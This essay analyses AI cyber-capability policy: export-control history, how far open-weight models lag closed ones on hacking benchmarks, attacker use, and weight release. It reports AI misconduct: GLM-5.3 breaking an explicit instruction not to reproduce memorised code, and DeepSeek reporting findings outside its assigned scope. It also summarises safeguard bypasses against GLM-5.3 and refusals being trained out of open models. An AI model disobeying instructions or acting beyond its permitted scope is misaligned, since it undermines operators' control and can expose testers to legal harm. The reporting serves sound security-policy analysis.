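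Security researchers routinely share that knowledge across borders. Someone in Canada who finds a flaw in a German company's product may need to send a working exploit to prove it, which could require an export licence under a literal reading of the rules. In 2015, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unclear how the rules applied. The same year, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to implement the controls. The draft received more than 200 comments, many of them hostile, and the department did not put it into force.

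In December 2017, Wassenaar's members amended the controls to exempt technical knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and narrowed the software controls to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. Help Net Security quotes Baloo recalling the effort to explain to governments that vulnerability research is defensive work. She sees a similar pattern in the 1990s export controls on encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders.

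The comparison with AI holds in one important respect, because a rule that defines danger by what software or information can do will also restrict defenders, who use the same software and information. Such a rule can also deter work it allows, because cautious people avoid anything close to what it forbids. A security team that has had several tasks interrupted may stop using a model even for work the model would have allowed.

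The 2017 legal exemption for disclosing vulnerabilities is harder to copy. It can depend on a person's purpose because officials can investigate later and prosecute someone who lied. A classifier has to decide within seconds, and by the time the developer discovers a lie, the attacker may have a working exploit. Verifying users comes closest to the legal solution because it gives the developer a real person to hold responsible.

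AI developers can also correct their mistakes much faster than governments. Wassenaar's members took four years to agree on amendments to the export rules, while Anthropic relaxed its rules on searching source code for flaws within about three months of releasing Fable 5. Defenders who find one company's model too restrictive can try another, which they couldn't do with a law. But a developer can change a classifier overnight without explaining exactly what it now blocks, whereas governments had to publish the export rules and could face challenges to them.

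### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that penetration testers use to imitate an intruder already inside a network. Its owner, Fortra, checks customers before selling them a licence. Criminals, including ransomware gangs, got around these checks by using pirated copies.

In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which shares security information among healthcare organisations, obtained a US court order allowing them to disrupt the servers that criminals used to run these copies. Britain's National Crime Agency followed in June 2024 by leading a police operation. According to Europol, investigators alerted service providers in 27 countries to 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use, and 593 of them were offline by the end of the week.

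Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years. It also said the average time from detecting a copy to taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Legitimate testers kept their tool throughout, so this looks like a considerable success that placed little burden on defenders.

The 80% figure needs some caution because Fortra was counting copies of its own product, and only those that investigators could see. The figure also measures the use of one tool, not the number of attacks. Some criminals had already moved to similar programs, including free ones such as Sliver. If 800 of 1,000 criminals stopped using Cobalt Strike, but 600 of those 800 switched to something equally good, the number of capable attackers would have fallen by only 20%.

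This precedent supports the basic idea of trusted access, but it also shows that vetting buyers achieves little once people can copy the product. AI developers are in a stronger position as long as they keep a model's weights on their own servers. A customer who leaves Daybreak can't take GPT-6 Cyber with them, and OpenAI can close a stolen account in minutes without going to court.

If someone stole a model's weights, its developer would be in a weaker position than Fortra was. Criminals who use Cobalt Strike need a server that infected machines can contact over the internet, so investigators can look for those servers and ask providers to shut them down. A stolen model can find flaws and write exploits on a private computer that never contacts a victim, so investigators have far less to find.

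## How much do controls achieve when attackers have open-weight models?

Anyone, including criminals, can download an open-weight model and run it in private. Saxe bases much of his July 2026 case against restricting closed models on this.

Saxe argues that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. Attackers can train the refusals out of an open model and then train it further on offensive work, which may make it more useful to them than a closed model with better test scores. They also avoid the teams that look for and block abuse of closed models. Saxe therefore doubts that attackers will rely heavily on closed models. Defenders do rely on closed models, so they bear most of the burden of applying for access and having requests wrongly blocked. He also thinks that stopping the spread of these abilities would take more cooperation between the United States and China than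 the two countries have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

Saxe adds that the danger looks exaggerated, because attackers have had AI help with deceptive messages for years and it hasn't transformed their operations. This weakens his argument a little, since if good models have done so little for attackers, defenders may not lose much by waiting a few months for the best ones. His argument depends more on his claims that the lag is short and that attackers can manage without closed models.

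### How testers measure the lag

Testers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that scored about as well and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, does this for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

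AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight require an expert with more than ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models from February at every level of difficulty. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, where GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

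Barry's later estimate for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of cyber capability and Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Open-weight model | Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
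| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's main estimate is that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI is more confident in its results on short tasks, because it has many of them and only a few cyber ranges. Barry's figure suggests that the lag did not shrink further over the summer, although the two methods differ too much to establish a trend.

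These figures show when closed models had the abilities that open models have now, not when open models will catch up with today's best closed models. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

At first it looked as if they might not. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the benchmark for exploit development, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading US models. It never managed to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the US models did so in 20 on average. (A model with a 7% chance on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in 20, so the zero doesn't prove that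 Kimi K3 can't do it.)

That reassurance lasted about a month. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete exploits by itself. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models without safeguards look dangerous, but CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

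Irregular's results were more modest. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and it was similar to the progress closed models began to make with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months earlier.

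GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, they will match it between January and April 2027. Most defenders will have had less than the full lag to prepare. For example, a security team that first got access to Astra's advanced cyber skills through GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, would have two to five months.

### Why a lag in tests may differ from a lag in real attacks

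Testers measured the lag between open and closed models with the closed models' safeguards switched off. A criminal with an ordinary account gets a closed model with its safeguards on, and the public version of Astra refuses to write exploits. For that criminal, GLM-5.3 may already be the better tool. Saxe can fairly say that the measured lag overstates how much attackers lose by using open models instead of the closed models available to them. But the comparison also supports the safeguards, since they are the reason criminals have to use the weaker model.

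Price also matters. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help a great deal if the attacker is willing to break into any of 71 companies, but little against a single bank if every attempt fails at the same step.

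Two tests from autumn 2026 suggest that open models come closest to closed ones on simple tasks. The evaluation company Vals built two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, and a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met 81%. In the harder scenario, which required going through one company to reach another, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and GPT-6 Sol met 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

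The security firm A Security tested models on web applications in which it had planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five commercial models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security created the applications for the test, so no model could have memorised the answers. However, the models had a list of leads to follow, which made the task much easier than attacking an unfamiliar network.

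Memorisation did affect some of GLM-5.3's other results. Irregular asked it to find flaws planted in open-source code, and in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, code the model recalled from training contributed to the success. A hospital's own booking system would not be in the training data, so a model that depends on recall should do worse there. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes the broader point that he thinks open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones, and he cites the larger gap on AISI's ranges.

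Reports from June are consistent with this. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. But GuidePoint Security's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware found in real use weren't very good. Both observations predate GLM-5.3.

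Open models could also do better in practice than in tests. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that a cheap open model can equal a frontier model if it runs inside better software, which divides up the work and coordinates several models. The essay's main example is the security company Aisle, which reproduced Mythos Preview's discoveries with a smaller model, although finding a known flaw again is easier than discovering it. A patient criminal group could also tune its setup for open models, which AISI did not do in its tests.

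Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps private. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the US lead over China at only six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it quite possible that China had very good models it had not released, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If he is right, the lag measured from released models is a poor guide to what a hostile state can do, though it remains a fair guide to what ordinary criminals can download.

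### What attackers were using in November 2026

On 24 November the NCSC published advice on attacks that use automated penetration-testing tools. Attackers were combining these tools with cheap, efficient open models or with illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

The warning supports Saxe's claim that restrictions on closed models leave attackers with other options, but it counts against his expectation that attackers will mostly avoid closed models. If open models served them just as well, fewer would have reason to pay a reseller. This is only moderate evidence that they value the closed models' extra ability, because some may find resold access cheaper than renting computers to run a large open model. The state-linked group that Anthropic caught using Claude in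 2025 is another sign that monitoring doesn't deter every attacker.

Press accounts of the notice don't give the share of attacks that used each kind of model. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how many attacks better control of closed models would have prevented. AI companies can do something about resold access by checking accounts and looking for customers who pass on other people's requests. Refusing exploit development to every ordinary user would do much less, because these attackers mostly relied on weak passwords and similar lapses. UA.News reports that they weren't using known, unpatched vulnerabilities.

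The NCSC's advice works whichever model the attacker has. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it includes limiting how many requests an account can make, removing services from the public internet, and planting decoys that no legitimate user would touch, so an intruding agent that touches one sets off an alarm and wastes its budget.

### What a delay is worth

The main reply to Saxe is that it matters when attackers get the most dangerous abilities, even if they will get them eventually. AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

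Suppose, with invented figures, that a new ability would let attackers do $100 million of extra damage a month. Keeping it from them for six months prevents $600 million of damage, even if nobody patches anything. If defenders also use those six months to reduce later damage by 20%, they save another $20 million a month once attackers have the ability. After 30 months of that, they have saved a further $600 million.

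Saxe's objection affects the two savings differently. If open models already give attackers 90% of the ability, the delay prevents only $60 million of damage in six months, and the burden on defenders could easily exceed that. The 20% reduction would still be worth having, but defenders might achieve it sooner if more of them had the model. The case for restriction therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and it is strongest for abilities that no open model has yet. As of late 2026, open models can explain a known flaw or scan a small network, but they probably can't find and combine zero-days in a hardened browser.

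A developer that accepted this reasoning would relax its controls on a task once open models could do it well. It would need to test open models regularly and decide how reliably they must complete a task before it relaxes controls. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models in AISI's earlier tests completed it six or seven times.

Controls on closed models may also lengthen the lag. Developers sometimes train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at general work. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive answers, so Moonshot would have had few of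 them to copy. If this is right, Saxe's policy of making cyber skills widely available in closed models would help rival developers reproduce those skills sooner.

The evidence for this is thin, because the accusation is unproven and GLM-5.3 was good at exploits only a month later. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that distilled models don't match the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skills as a counterexample.

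### What defenders can do in six months

Defenders can search a lot of code in six months. In one month, nine UK government organisations spent a total of £13,000 on tokens using AI models to look for weaknesses, according to the government's account, *When AI leaves the lab*. They repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses they found.

There is also some evidence that early access increases the number of flaws found. Mediafax reproduces a social media post about a paper on 13 large US firms that received Mythos Preview in April. The firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join the programme, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms outside China. Even the smaller figure is uncertain evidence of a benefit, because Anthropic chose the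 13 firms and the paper counts disclosed flaws rather than prevented attacks.

Installing patches is slower. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 systems. It can update 700 within two months, replacing another 200 would take a year and a half, and nobody can update the last 100. A six-month delay is long enough to protect the 700, and a two-year delay would protect 900. No delay would protect the last 100, which the organisation has to disconnect or replace.

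Organisations have many systems that are slow to fix. Nearly a third of the UK government's IT is legacy technology, and half the vulnerable systems have no fully funded plan for repair, according to a security consultant's summary of National Audit Office findings quoted by CPO Magazine. A department that learns of a flaw in such a system in January may not have the money to replace the system until the next budget, and by then an open model could have found the flaw too. The NCSC advises taking systems offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them properly, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

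A successful search also produces many patches at once. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their technology, The Record reports. Defenders can't easily automate this work. The NCSC's Dave Chismon says the obstacles to using AI agents in defence are more often organisational than technical, because a defender, unlike an attacker, has to show that an automated change won't break the business. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow and thinks automated defence may struggle to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

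A delay is therefore most valuable for software whose makers can write a patch quickly and deliver it automatically, such as browsers and phones. It does little about the weak passwords and exposed services behind the autumn's attacks, because organisations had already had years to fix them. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement attributes these long-standing weaknesses to "tech on the cheap", and delaying a better open model by a few months would not change organisations' budgets.

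### Should developers release the weights of cyber-capable models?

Open weights have clear advantages for defenders, who can run the model on their own machines without sending sensitive records to anyone, adapt it to their work, and keep using it for as long as they like. When Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 in June, its customers lost access overnight, which could not have happened with a downloaded copy. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence against OpenAI's agents in July. If closed models refuse a team's requests, a somewhat weaker open-weight model that answers them is much better than no model at all.

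The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". After a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic took less than three weeks to return the model to the public with a new classifier. Z.ai cannot make a similar repair to every copy of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

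Chinese developers have taken some precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Two weeks is enough time to fix an obvious fault, but far too little for most organisations to prepare, and Anthropic's results suggest that the extra safeguards were weak. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before releasing the weights, which gave the British and American institutes time to publish their assessment first. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then released the weights under its own licence. Ransomware gangs will ignore that licence, though it can restrain companies that fear a lawsuit.

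Some experts feared that the release of GLM-5.3 would make exceptional hacking ability free to download, while others thought it would let everyone defend themselves, according to Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026). AISI, the British government's institute, recognises both the benefits and the danger. It favours combining partial measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, and acknowledges that none of them guarantees safety.

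Saxe wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models as well. He accepts that this would give attackers more capability that nobody can monitor, but he worries more about democracies running most of their AI on models that China indirectly controls, with those models executing commands on important servers. A downloaded model doesn't have to report to its maker, so this danger is mainly that somebody has trained hidden behaviour into it, which would be hard to rule out by testing.

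Defenders have a more immediate reason to be cautious with the current open models. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit instruction not to reproduce code from memory. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned lead at least 4.5% of the time, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. Such behavior would matter little to a criminal, but a penetration tester could be breaking the law if their agent accesses a server they don't have permission to test.

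The argument that released weights can't be recalled is strongest against the first open model to reach a new level of ability. An American company that released a model no better at attacks than GLM-5.3 would add fairly little to what criminals can already download, and would give defenders an alternative to Chinese models. Releasing the weights of something like Astra would be very different, because it would immediately give everyone abilities that controls now delay. A company that waits and turns out to have been too cautious can still publish the weights six months later.
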